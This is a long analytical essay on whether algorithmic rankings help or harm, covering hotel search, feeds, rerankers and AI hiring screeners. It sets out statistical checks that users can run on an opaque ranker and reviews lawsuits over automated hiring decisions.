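The two findings are consistent. A high position brings a hotel more visitors but doesn't make each visitor more likely to book. Out of 10,000 people who see an average hotel in the list, about 439 open its page and 27 book it, or 6% of those who open it. When the hotel moves to the top, about 182 more people open its page. If 6% of them also book, the hotel gets 11 more bookings, close to the 10 that Greminger estimated.

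Greminger then built a model of how people scroll and click, and used it to simulate three rankings. The table shows the change from a random order:

| | Expedia's own ranking | Ranking for revenue | Ranking for consumers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | +1.40% | +10.54% | +5.88% |
| Number of bookings | +1.83% | +9.78% | +12.09% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.43% | +0.70% | −5.54% |
| Consumer welfare, all searches | +$0.02 | +$0.08 | +$0.11 |
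| Consumer welfare, searches with a booking | +$2.15 | +$9.30 | +$12.20 |

Consumer welfare here means the value a person gets from their choice, minus the effort of searching for it. By this measure, Expedia's ranking did only slightly better than a random order, perhaps because every listed hotel already matched the customer's destination and dates. Choosing which items to list may matter more than ordering them.

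Ranking for revenue also helped consumers in this model, because good hotels gain the most bookings from a high position. That result depends on the model. Ursu and, later, Compiani and colleagues fitted an older kind of model to the same data and found more conflict between the platform's interests and its customers'. Compiani and colleagues found that ranking for revenue substantially reduced consumer welfare. Greminger argues that the older kind of model underestimates how much bookings fall further down the list, and shows that the new one fits this decline better.

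The released data also leaves out anyone who looked at a shuffled list and gave up without clicking, because every search in the random sample includes at least one click. This may make the random order look better than it was. The simulation also leaves out hotels that pay for a better position.

### Shuffled search results

Sirotkin (2012), in *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics*, asked people whether they were satisfied with search results, which clicks and bookings don't show. The 31 participants, mostly students, contributed 42 searches and saw the results either in the search engine's original order or shuffled. Average satisfaction was 0.79 for the original order and 0.65 for the shuffled order, where 1 would mean that everybody was satisfied.

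This is weak evidence, as Sirotkin acknowledges. The study collected only 169 satisfaction ratings. If these were split evenly between the two lists, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in 25, and more often because the same people gave several ratings each. The shuffled list also did notably well. As with the hotels, the search engine had already selected the pages.

*Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction* (2021) reports a similar result for lists that were only partly rearranged. Significantly more participants preferred the real search pages than preferred versions with lower-ranked results moved to the top, and many said the real pages were more relevant and reliable.

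People may also read a list differently if they can tell that it is random. Thumbtack, a marketplace for plumbers, cleaners and other professionals, decided not to shuffle whole lists to measure the position effect, according to *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022). Shuffling would have given customers visibly worse results, and those who noticed might have stopped trusting the order and given equal attention to a fixed number of professionals. The company instead swapped one pair of adjacent professionals in each search.

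The same concern applies to comparisons with a random list. If people don't know the list is shuffled, they may stop near the top because they assume the best items are there. The unsorted list would then look worse than it would in an office where everyone knew the order meant nothing.

### Menus that rearrange themselves

A fixed order is the natural baseline for a list that somebody uses many times a day, such as a software menu. Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus Static Menus*, gave 63 people 24 tasks. The menu stayed the same for half of the tasks and moved the most frequently used items to the top for the other half. People who started with the changing menu were significantly slower than those who started with the fixed one. The type of menu made no difference to their speed in the second half, but 81% of participants preferred the fixed menu.

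Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, had 27 people try a milder version in which only the top four items could change. A menu with four fixed items at the top was still faster than one that updated those items based on how recently and often they were used. Most participants preferred a third version, which let them choose the top four themselves.

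The delay is more likely to have come from people having to search again when a menu they remembered changed than from poor predictions, since the changing menus put sensible items at the top. The old order was informative only to people who had learned it. A caseworker could have the same problem if her list changed every night and she had to look for the files she was halfway through. Reordering matters much less for a queue of new X-rays, since a radiologist normally reads each one once.

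### Ranked and chronological feeds

Researchers usually compare a social media ranking with reverse chronological order, which puts the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that switched a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to this order for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

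The fall in time spent suggests that the ranking was good for the platforms, but not necessarily for readers, who may have used the extra time for something better.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from the ranked feed and a chronological one. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranker chose for them. The ranker was designed to increase engagement, such as likes and replies, and people often reply to posts that annoy them.

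Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users of X (formerly Twitter) to a chronological or a ranked feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from chronological to ranked became more active and shifted towards conservative positions on several issues. Switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

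Turning off a ranking therefore doesn't necessarily undo its effects, and a test that only turns it off can miss them. These feeds also differ in more than the order of posts, because the ranked feed on X adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

### Rankers that reorder another ranker's list

Many search systems use two rankers. A fast one selects perhaps 100 documents, and a slower one, called a reranker, reorders them. The baseline is then the first ranker's order, which may already be good. The tests below are computational, since they mostly compare each order with existing judgements of which documents are relevant, but they show how a second ranking can make a list worse.

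Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, found that having rerankers score more documents improved the results at first, but then made them worse. Rare mistakes are one possible cause. Suppose a reranker gives a very high score to 1 in 100 irrelevant documents. With 50 documents, it will usually make at most one such mistake. With 1,000, it will make about ten, enough to fill the first page of results.

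Newer tests have found smaller effects at moderate depths:

- In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the benefit of reranking more documents levelled off, and sometimes reversed, after about 30 documents on one set of questions and 40 on another. The outcome here was the quality of answers that software wrote from the documents.
- In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), reranking 100 documents instead of 50 roughly doubled the cost and made no clear difference to quality.

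Rerankers can also do badly because they were developed for different material. In *SciRet* (2026), a reranker trained on general web searches reduced the share of relevant results in the top five from 60% to 40% on a collection of scientific papers. On a larger collection, the share fell to 37%.

*Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) compares several rerankers on research about *Dictyostelium*, a kind of amoeba. Each search scored 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or zero if the top ten contained none. A simple word-matching formula averaged 0.593. A small general-purpose reranker lowered this to 0.541, while one trained on biomedical searches raised it to 0.650 and a large one based on a language model to 0.707. Adding a reranker can therefore help a great deal, but a user can't assume it will.

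A good initial ranking leaves less room for reranking to improve it. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) reports that replacing a word-matching first stage with a stronger one sharply reduced the benefit of reranking. In *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026), one reranker worsened the results of the two strongest first-stage rankers.

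### Which predicted harms have appeared

Evidence from practice or from tests on real documents now supports two of the conditions that the mathematical models identify. Rerankers and changing menus sometimes did worse than an order that already carried information. Twitter's feed was designed to increase engagement, and readers were no more pleased with the political posts it selected than with those shown in date order.

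None of these comparisons found a ranker that did worse than a random shuffle. Whenever a ranking did harm, it had replaced an order that already had some merit, such as a fixed menu or another ranker's list. An office that sorts its files by hearing date therefore has more reason to be cautious about a new ranker than an office that keeps them in no useful order.

There is less evidence on the other conditions. None of these studies measured whether people stopped reading a ranked list too early. Greminger's simulation holds hotel prices fixed, so it can't show whether top-ranked hotels would raise them. The LungIMPACT researchers recorded the software's findings for each X-ray and whether the ranking was on that day, so they could check whether patients with missed cancers waited longer for their reports when it was on. But with only 55 such patients, they could probably detect only a large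 delay.

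## Checks a user can run without seeing inside the model

A caseworker or recruiter may be able to check an opaque ranker by giving it carefully chosen inputs and looking at the output, or by reading some of the files it ranked lowest. They usually can't switch the ranking on and off on random days and compare the results, as a hospital trust can.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that users need this kind of testing more than explanations. Their position paper is about explanations that a second, simpler model provides after the opaque model has produced an output. Like Rudin, they argue that such an explanation can't match the opaque model completely, so it is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, which they call verification. They also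 distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which means depending on a system because it performs consistently. A caseworker could rely on a well-tested ranker without knowing how it works.

The argument against explanations, like Rudin's, is weaker when applied to a single placement. Another, practical objection is that a test can find a fault without showing its cause. If the caseworker finds two urgent files near the bottom of the list, she knows that the ranker misses some urgent files, but not whether the cause is handwriting, short letters or letters in Polish. The developer needs to know the cause to fix the ranker. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, so the two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. Testing first does help by showing which placements need an explanation.

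### Submit the same item twice

A user can test whether a ranker is consistent by submitting the same item several times and comparing the spread of its scores with the gaps between neighbours in the list. Suppose the job applicant in 40th place scored 71.4, the one in 41st scored 71.2, and repeated scores for the same CV vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Even if the 0.2-point gap is real, scoring both CVs again would reverse their order about 39% of the time, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

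The campaign group Privacy International ran this check on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 (*Technical Annex*, 2026). Staff signed up for free trials as an employer and posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One researcher applied to all ten legal officer listings with the same CV, and another did the same for the technologist listings. They also sent ten copies of each CV to a single listing. Finally, they applied to the ten listings again with CVs written by ChatGPT.

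Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* gives these scores for identical applications to identical listings:

| Platform and role | Human-written CV | ChatGPT CV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talenteria, legal officer (out of 10) | 5.5 to 7.23 | Differed by up to 0.44 |
| Talenteria, technologist (out of 10) | 1.9 to 3.3 | 4.57, except for one 4.4 |
| Manatal, technologist | 28% for eight of the ten | As low as 55% and as high as 78% |

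The researchers then set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. It rejected two of the legal officer applications and passed the rest, although all of them used the same CV. If there were ten applications, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The test therefore shows that an applicant's result depended partly on luck, but it doesn't show how much.

Talenteria also failed to apply the threshold properly. All the technologist applications scored below 6, but only two went into the "reject" folder, and others with the same score of 2.83 did not. Two legal officer applications below 6 and one with a 7 ended up in no folder. Privacy International could not tell why. An accurate explanation of the scores would not have revealed this fault, because it happened after the scoring.

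On Talenteria, the lowest score for the ChatGPT technologist CV was more than a point above the highest score for the human-written one, even though the ChatGPT CV had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" in place of a degree. Privacy International calls this "AI favouritism" but suggests that keyword matching may be the cause. The researchers had pasted the whole job listing into ChatGPT, so its CVs probably repeated much of the listing's wording. A third CV, written by a person who copied that wording, would have shown whether authorship or keywords made the difference.

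Talenteria (2026) responded that it does not deliberately favour AI-written CVs, and that a CV tailored to the listing may score higher because it contains more matching terms. It accepted that scores can vary, but said human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It also said it had replaced OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models with GPT-5 models, made the scoring criteria more specific to each job, and enabled recruiters to override the score. Manatal did not respond.

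Talenteria is right that people are inconsistent too, and an employer could measure this by giving two recruiters the same CVs. But a recruiter who sees a score of 7.23 has no hint that it could have been 5.5. Unlike people, software can also easily score every CV four times and average the results, which halves the random spread if the errors are independent.

Submitting the same CV more than once and comparing the scores can't detect consistent mistakes. A ranker that ignored the second page of every CV could give each one the same wrong score every time. Software may also store its first answer and return it for any duplicate, which would make the ranker look more stable than it is.

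### Change one detail that should not matter

A user can test whether an irrelevant detail, such as an applicant's name, affects a score by scoring two copies of an item that differ only in that detail. A single pair proves little if the ranker is inconsistent. On Talenteria, a one-point difference between two legal officer applications could easily have been chance. If the detail has no effect, the changed copy should score lower about half the time over many pairs. With ten pairs, there would be only about a 1% chance of it scoring lower in nine or more.

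*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) ran this check on four language models with 210 CVs for 14 jobs. It varied names associated with race and ethnicity, and Indian surnames associated with particular castes, and found little or no bias. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and found that they selected equally qualified people from different groups at different rates. In software engineering, some models favoured Black candidates and women. The two studies used different models and different signals, and the second included explicit signals, such as an award from a professional association for a particular demographic group. A ranker that shows no bias when only names are changed might still show bias when such awards are added.

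The detail can also be the layout or style of a document. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, varied the wording, structure and polish of CVs, as well as how cleanly software had extracted the text. They discarded any version that changed the applicant's qualifications. Across six set-ups with open models, those that were good at identifying stronger candidates did not necessarily make stable decisions about the same candidate, so an employer has to test for both.

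This check covers only the details that somebody thinks to change, which is its main weakness. Changing the name on a CV won't reveal whether the ranker penalises a postcode or a gap in employment.

### A medical student's reconstruction of a screening tool

An outsider who can't submit test items to the real ranker may try to build a copy. Chad Markey, a US medical student, did this after applying to 82 residency programmes (hospital training after medical school) for the 2025–2026 cycle. He received many rejections despite good grades and at least ten published papers. WIRED investigated his story, and the technology news site Futurism and the employment-law column Labor Days later summarised it.

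Markey had taken three leaves of absence because of an autoimmune disease. He suspected that Cortex, a screening tool made by Thalamus, was penalising him for how his application described them. According to Labor Days, he reconstructed the software from the company's patents with AI coding tools and tested it on 6,000 synthetic applicants he had created. The reconstruction strongly favoured medically accurate descriptions of a leave over "personal reasons".

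Markey's result shows that a tool built this way could penalise vague wording, which is a good reason to test Cortex itself, but it doesn't show that Cortex did so. The software a company runs may differ from what its patent describes, and anyone who builds software from a patent has to fill in details that the patent leaves out. Labor Days goes too far when it writes that the algorithm rejected him. Futurism describes ten offers that Markey received after emailing residency administrators directly as "smoking guns", but a personal email could have helped him whether or not Cortex had lowered his ranking.

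Thalamus denied that it scored or ranked any applicants with an algorithm in that cycle. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the application service, also says Thalamus does not use AI to score, filter, sort or reject applications. Thalamus does use software to extract grades from transcripts and put them on a common scale, and AI to read personal statements and assess characteristics such as interest in an academic career. The AAMC's page describes the tool but is not an independent test of it. Seeing an assessment could also influence someone reading an application, even if the software never ranks anybody.

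The best-documented fault in the Cortex tool is that it sometimes showed the wrong grades. An editorial in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope* reported persistent errors. A residency programme can check for wrong grades by comparing a few on the screen with the original transcripts.

Testing Markey's suspicion directly would require submitting applications to Cortex that differ only in how they describe the leave. Thalamus could do this, and perhaps one of the roughly 1,500 programmes that it says use Cortex could too.

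### Shuffle the input

A language model that ranks a whole list can be sensitive to input order, as in the earlier test with films. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) measures this sensitivity as follows:

1. Shuffle the items, ask the model to rank them, and keep the result.
2. Repeat this several times with the same items.
3. Calculate Kendall's tau for every pair of results and take the average.

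Suppose three shuffled runs return A, B, C, then A, B, C again, then B, A, C. The first two agree, so their tau is 1. The third reverses one of three pairs, so its tau with each of the others is 1/3. The average is 0.56. Language models can also vary when the input stays the same, so it helps to do the same number of runs without shuffling. If those average 0.9, most of the inconsistency in the shuffled runs comes from the input order.

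The order of candidates in the input can have a large effect on a model's ranking. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 to rank musical instruments for a customer, with the right item placed 1st, 10th or 20th in the input and the other candidates unchanged. The model ranked the right item noticeably higher when it came first. Roy and colleagues likewise found that the order of two CVs significantly affected which one a model chose.

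Reversing the order of the input documents lowered the average score of the reranker in *ResRank* (2026) by over 6 points on BEIR, a standard set of search tests. The reranker did best when a word-matching search had already sorted the documents, because the more relevant ones came early. *ResRank* argues that order sensitivity therefore matters less in practice. That is reasonable for search engines, but job applications often arrive in no useful order, so an applicant's rank could depend on when she applied.

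A ranker can pass a check that each input position does equally well on average and still give inconsistent rankings. One that sorted applicants at random would pass, but any two applicants would swap places between runs half the time. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) similarly finds that consistency can diverge from both accuracy and the usual measure of position bias.

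An operator can avoid the problem by scoring each item separately. Such a ranker passes the shuffle test automatically, however poor its scores are.

### Plant items whose right place is known

The checks so far test for consistency, but a consistent ranker can still rank items badly. To test whether it finds the right items, a user can add some whose correct place is already known and check where it ranks them.

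Castleman and colleagues created CVs for 186 real job descriptions. They started with a CV that had exactly the required qualifications, made weaker versions by removing some, and made stronger versions by adding qualifications that the employer preferred but did not require. The stronger candidate in each pair had all of the weaker one's qualifications and at least one more, so the employer should prefer the stronger candidate however much weight it gives to each qualification.

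Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, chose the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Larger and newer models generally did better, but many of the nine models scored 95% or lower. When two candidates were equally qualified and the models were allowed to call a tie, they often picked one anyway.

Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally distinguished stronger from weaker CVs better than pass-or-fail judgments did. If a language model misses obvious differences between CVs, an employer could try asking it for a score before looking for another model.

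In the caseworker's office, a colleague could write ten realistic urgent files and mix them with 190 real ones. If nine of the ten appear in the first 40 places in the ranking, the ranker's true success rate on files like these could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Fifty planted files would give a much narrower range, and the office could spread them over several weeks. Someone has to remove the planted files before they take up a colleague's time or a real applicant's place.

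Invented items are usually clearer than real ones and contain only the problems their author thought of. If DWP staff planted messages containing the key words used to create their flagging tool's training data, the tool would probably flag nearly all of them and still miss real emergencies described in other words.

### Compare with a simple rule

An expensive ranker should do better than a rule that anyone could apply in a spreadsheet, such as sorting files by hearing date. The user can sort the list both ways and take the first 40 files from each ordering. They only need to read the files that appear in one set of 40 but not the other, because files in both can't affect the comparison.

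Suppose the two versions share 28 files, which leaves 12 that only the ranker chose and 12 that only the rule chose. A colleague reads these 24 without knowing which are which, and finds 7 urgent files among the ranker's and 3 among the rule's. Two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time, so the office should repeat the comparison over several weeks before paying for the ranker or getting rid of it.

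This check does not detect urgent files that both methods miss. For example, if a file with no hearing describes a threat of violence in unusual language, neither a hearing date nor a keyword ranker would identify it as urgent.

### Read a random sample of the unread files

The caseworker can learn about the 160 files she would normally leave unread by reading a sample of them, which she should pick with a random number generator. If she read on from position 41 instead, she would probably find a higher share of urgent files than in the unread part as a whole, and if she started from the bottom, she would probably find a lower share.

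Suppose she reads 30 of the 160 and none is urgent. If m of the 160 are urgent, the chance of this happening is

P(none) = C(160 − m, 30) / C(160, 30)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from n. With 13 urgent files, the chance is 6.0%, and with 14 it is 4.7%. At 95% confidence, she can therefore rule out 14 or more urgent files but not 13.

Finding no urgent files in a sample of 30 doesn't establish that the ranker caught them all. If she found 12 urgent files in the first 40, the total could be between 12 and 25, so the ranker's recall could be between 48% and 100%. If 8 urgent files remained, as in the earlier example with 20 in total, a sample of 30 would miss them all about 18% of the time.

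| Files sampled from the 160, none urgent | Most urgent files that could remain, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 40 |
| 30 | 13 |
| 60 | 6 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 153 | 0 |

To rule out even one missed file, she would have to read nearly all of them. But she can combine samples from different days. If she reads 30 unread files a day for ten days and finds no urgent ones, that result is compatible with at most 14 urgent files among all 1,600, or 1.4 a day on average. This limit covers the ten days as a whole, so it can't rule out that many of those files came from a single day.

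If the sample contains urgent files, she can use it to estimate how many there are among the 160. Two in 30 would suggest about 11, which would be a good reason to keep reading.

### Deciding when to stop reading

Lawyers and medical researchers face the same problem with much longer lists. In a lawsuit, one side may have to find every relevant document in a collection of millions. Its lawyers often use software to rank the documents, read from the top until few of the documents they reach are relevant, and then read a random sample of the rest. They call this last step an elusion test, because it estimates how many relevant documents eluded the review.

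Suppose lawyers have found 4,500 relevant documents and plan to leave 100,000 unread. They sample 2,400 of these and find 12 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.5%. This suggests that about 500 relevant documents remain, which would put their recall at 90%, with a 95% range of roughly 84% to 95%. A vendor that quotes only the elusion rate can make a mediocre search look excellent, because even a rate of 0.5% can mean that the search missed about a tenth of the relevant documents.

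Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, often screen thousands of abstracts. Many use software that re-ranks the remaining abstracts after each decision, and some stop after a fixed number of irrelevant abstracts in a row, such as 50. But the software may only have run out of relevant studies it can detect, and others with unusual terminology could still be near the bottom of the ranking.

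*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes random sampling to decide when to stop screening. Suppose a researcher has read 1,000 of 5,000 abstracts and found 95 relevant ones. To claim a recall of at least 95%, she has to rule out the possibility that 6 or more relevant abstracts remain. At 95% confidence, she would need to read about 1,570 more, chosen at random, and find no relevant ones. She would still save nearly half of the work, compared with 80% if she had stopped at 1,000. On the test collections, the method reliably reached its target and saved an average of 17% of the work, while the older stopping rules in the comparison gave inconsistent results.

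The SAFE procedure, published by Boetje and van de Schoot in 2024, combines several stopping conditions and then uses a different ranker to look for relevant studies that the first one missed. This takes less effort than checking a random sample, and it can find more of the missed studies because the two rankers may have different weaknesses. It doesn't give the same statistical guarantee as a random sample, because a study that one ranker misses may be hard for the other to recognise too.

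The caseworker could also run a second ranker on her 160 unread files and read the few it ranks highest along with her random sample. She should count the two groups separately, since she can estimate how many urgent files remain only from the random sample.

### Access, changing models and the right order

The people with the most reason to check a ranking usually have the least access to it:

| Check | Ranked person | Reader | Operator |
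| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submit the same item twice | Rarely, as many employers reject duplicate applications | If the software lets them add items | Yes |
| Change one detail | Rarely, for the same reason | If the software lets them add items | Yes |
| Shuffle the input | No | If they control the input order | Yes |
| Plant known items | No | With the operator's permission | Yes |
| Compare with a simple rule | No | Yes, if they can see the whole list | Yes |
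| Sample the unread part | No | Yes, if they can open the files | Yes |

Privacy International got around this by signing up as an employer, which is possible when a vendor offers free trials. But a free trial may differ from the version large employers use, and the researchers could not see what a rejected applicant would be able to challenge.

A test result can also go out of date quickly. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a new model, and says the results from early 2026 may not reflect its current product. That may be true, but it did not publish new scores for the same CVs. An employer can keep a fixed set of test items and rerun them after every update. If the ranker changes halfway through the caseworker's ten days of sampling, she can't treat the samples as a test of one ranker.

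The hardest problem is that people may disagree about the right order. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) used three language models to imitate recruiters with different standards, and the models' final judgements differed for 39% of CVs. This shows how much a ranker's apparent accuracy could depend on whose judgement counts as correct, though it doesn't show how often human recruiters disagree.

A user can test a ranker without knowing the right order by submitting duplicates or shuffling the input and checking whether the ranker contradicts itself. Castleman and colleagues plant pairs in which one candidate has everything the other has and more, so the right order within each pair is clear. Most real pairs have no such clear order, since one candidate may have more experience and the other a better degree. Sampling the unread files still requires somebody to decide which ones are urgent. Two caseworkers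 could read the same 30 files separately, and if one finds no urgent files and the other finds three, they need to agree on what "urgent" means before they can judge the ranker.

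## Disputes over rankings and the means of contesting a placement

A ranked person who suspects a mistake needs some way to get it changed. The job applicant in 41st place could ask for any of five things:

| Request | What the employer would do | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct a fact | Record five years of experience instead of four, and score her again | It helps only if the ranker used that fact |
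| Change a criterion | Stop deducting points for a gap in employment | It changes other people's scores too |
| Human review | Have somebody read her application | The reviewer may defer to the score, or have nothing to compare her with |
| Rerun the list | Rank all 200 applicants again | The order may change by chance |
| Not be ranked | Assess her without the software | Without another way in, refusing means withdrawing |

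### Why 41st place is harder to contest than a refused loan

Correcting an error in a ranking can move someone else down. Suppose the recruitment software missed a year of the applicant's experience and she should have scored 71.9. Correcting this puts her in 40th place and moves the person who scored 71.4 down to 41st, though that person did nothing wrong. By contrast, a lender that finds it recorded a borrower's income wrongly can usually approve the loan without taking one away from anybody else.

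Other applicants may have the same fault in their records. If the software misreads dates in CVs with two columns, a fair employer would correct every affected record. Two of those people might then overtake her, which would leave her 42nd, one place lower than before she complained.

The employer can avoid some of this by reading 41 applications, but only if it hasn't yet filled the interview slots or the job. The applicant's evidence is also harder to get than a borrower's, because it includes a rival's application.

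A rerun can be misleading. If repeated scores vary as much as in the earlier example, a second run could rank her 40th even though nobody had corrected anything. Averaging several runs would be fairer.

### Eightfold: is a match score a consumer report?

In January 2026, two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, a company that sells recruitment software. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a US law from 1970 that covers credit bureaus and background-check companies. It gives people rights over "consumer reports", which include information about someone's personal characteristics that a company supplies for use in hiring decisions. If a match score is such a report:

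- The employer must tell applicants about it in a separate document and get their permission.
- Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a description of their rights.
- The company that made the report must tell them on request what information it holds and where it came from.
- That company must investigate disputed information, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify.

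*Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* (2026) alleges that Eightfold combines applications with data from elsewhere, such as social media profiles, then scores applicants from 0 to 5 and ranks them. The plaintiffs say employers often discard lower-ranked applicants before anybody reads their applications. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. She says she never received a copy of any report, so she had nothing to dispute.

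Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", according to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026). The case is now in federal court, where Eightfold has moved to dismiss it. As of early October 2026, the judge had not ruled on the motion or made any findings, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*.

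Much depends on whether Eightfold supplies reports or only the software employers use to assess their own applicants. An opinion piece, TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, takes the second view, arguing that selling a database doesn't make a company a reporting agency. The National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) adds that Eightfold arguably doesn't assemble information to provide reports to others, which the law requires of a reporting agency. The plaintiffs' best reply is that Eightfold itself advertises over 1.5 billion data points, some from public sources. The more a score depends on outside data, the harder it is to call it the employer's own assessment.

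Earlier guidance and case law don't settle the question. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2024 that supported the plaintiffs' view but has since rescinded it. The statute itself has not changed, as Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) points out. In 2022 a court held that a risk score for shop customers was not a consumer report, partly because it had no bearing on their eligibility for credit (Inside Class Actions, *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims*, 2022). That ruling should help Eightfold only a little, since the FCRA explicitly covers employment.

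Even if the plaintiffs win, these rights would suit a credit file better than a ranking. The FCRA doesn't require a reporting agency to disclose "risk scores or predictors" when someone asks for their file. An applicant might still get the score from the employer, which has to hand over a copy of the report. She could then dispute a wrong job date, but it is unclear how she could dispute a prediction. In their complaint, the plaintiffs say one factor in the score is "hireability", the likelihood that a candidate would join a company like the one hiring.

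The FCRA doesn't set how long an employer must wait after sending an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them. Employers commonly wait five business days, but investigating a dispute can take 30 days, and the employer can fill the job in the meantime.

Correcting a fact might not change the score, because scores come in steps of 0.5. That allows only 11 values, so 200 applicants would average about 18 per value. If the list used only these rounded scores, the cut-off at 40 would probably fall among applicants with the same score, and the tie-break would decide which of them were read.

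### Workday: discrimination against a group

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against him (*Mobley v. Workday*). He says employers that used the tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. Three other named plaintiffs have since joined the suit, and the claims now cover race, sex, age and disability.

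Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose 100 of the 200 applicants are 40 or older, and the top 40 places go to 14 of them and 26 younger applicants. The older group's selection rate is 14%, which is 54% of the younger group's 26%, and US regulators treat anything below 80% as a warning sign. If age made no difference, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in 20.

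These figures also can't show whether the applicant in 41st place missed an interview because of her age. If an unbiased ranking would have split the places evenly, six older applicants missed out, but the totals don't show which ones.

The rulings so far have decided which claims may proceed:

- In 2024 Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. She accepted that it could plausibly be an "agent" of employers that had delegated the rejection of candidates to it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that this was enough to survive a motion to dismiss, which is a much lower bar than a finding after trial.
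- In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people with age claims to join as a group. In July she ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features, so that applicants could be told about the case.
- On 22 June 2026 she allowed claims under California law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She dismissed one plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiff had not asked for permission to add it (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion To Dismiss*).

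In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They argue that Workday used the same screening architecture for all its customers, so a court can decide its effect for everyone at once, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday argues that each employer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has shown that the tools assessed most of these people's applications. Workday also says that its technology considers only qualifications and that it tests its products for bias. Lin plans a hearing on certification in March 2027. If she breaks up the group, Workday wants the members'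 claims dismissed in a way that leaves them free to sue individually.

Workday's point about configuration is serious, because a tool could disadvantage older applicants at one employer and not at another. But individual applicants usually can't find out whether a tool scored them, let alone how an employer had set it up, so requiring each applicant to prove this individually would end most of the claims. So far, no ruling in the Workday or Eightfold case has found an error in anyone's placement or ordered an employer to reconsider an application.

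### Uber and Ola: when human involvement is only symbolic

Article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR covers solely automated decisions that have serious effects and rest on a contract or the person's consent. The organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The article doesn't specify who should review the decision, how long the review may take or what the reviewer must look at.

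Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a person has a right to human review only if the decision was solely automated, so a company has an incentive to argue that a member of staff was already involved.

Uber made a similar argument about several drivers' accounts, which it had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. It said its staff had looked at the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that this involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. The court therefore treated the closures as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them.

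Two other rulings on the same day concerned how Uber and its rival Ola managed drivers who were still working. The court required both companies to explain automated decisions, including the allocation of rides. In Ola's case, this involved a fraud probability score and a profile of each driver's earnings. The companies could not withhold everything by claiming trade secrets.

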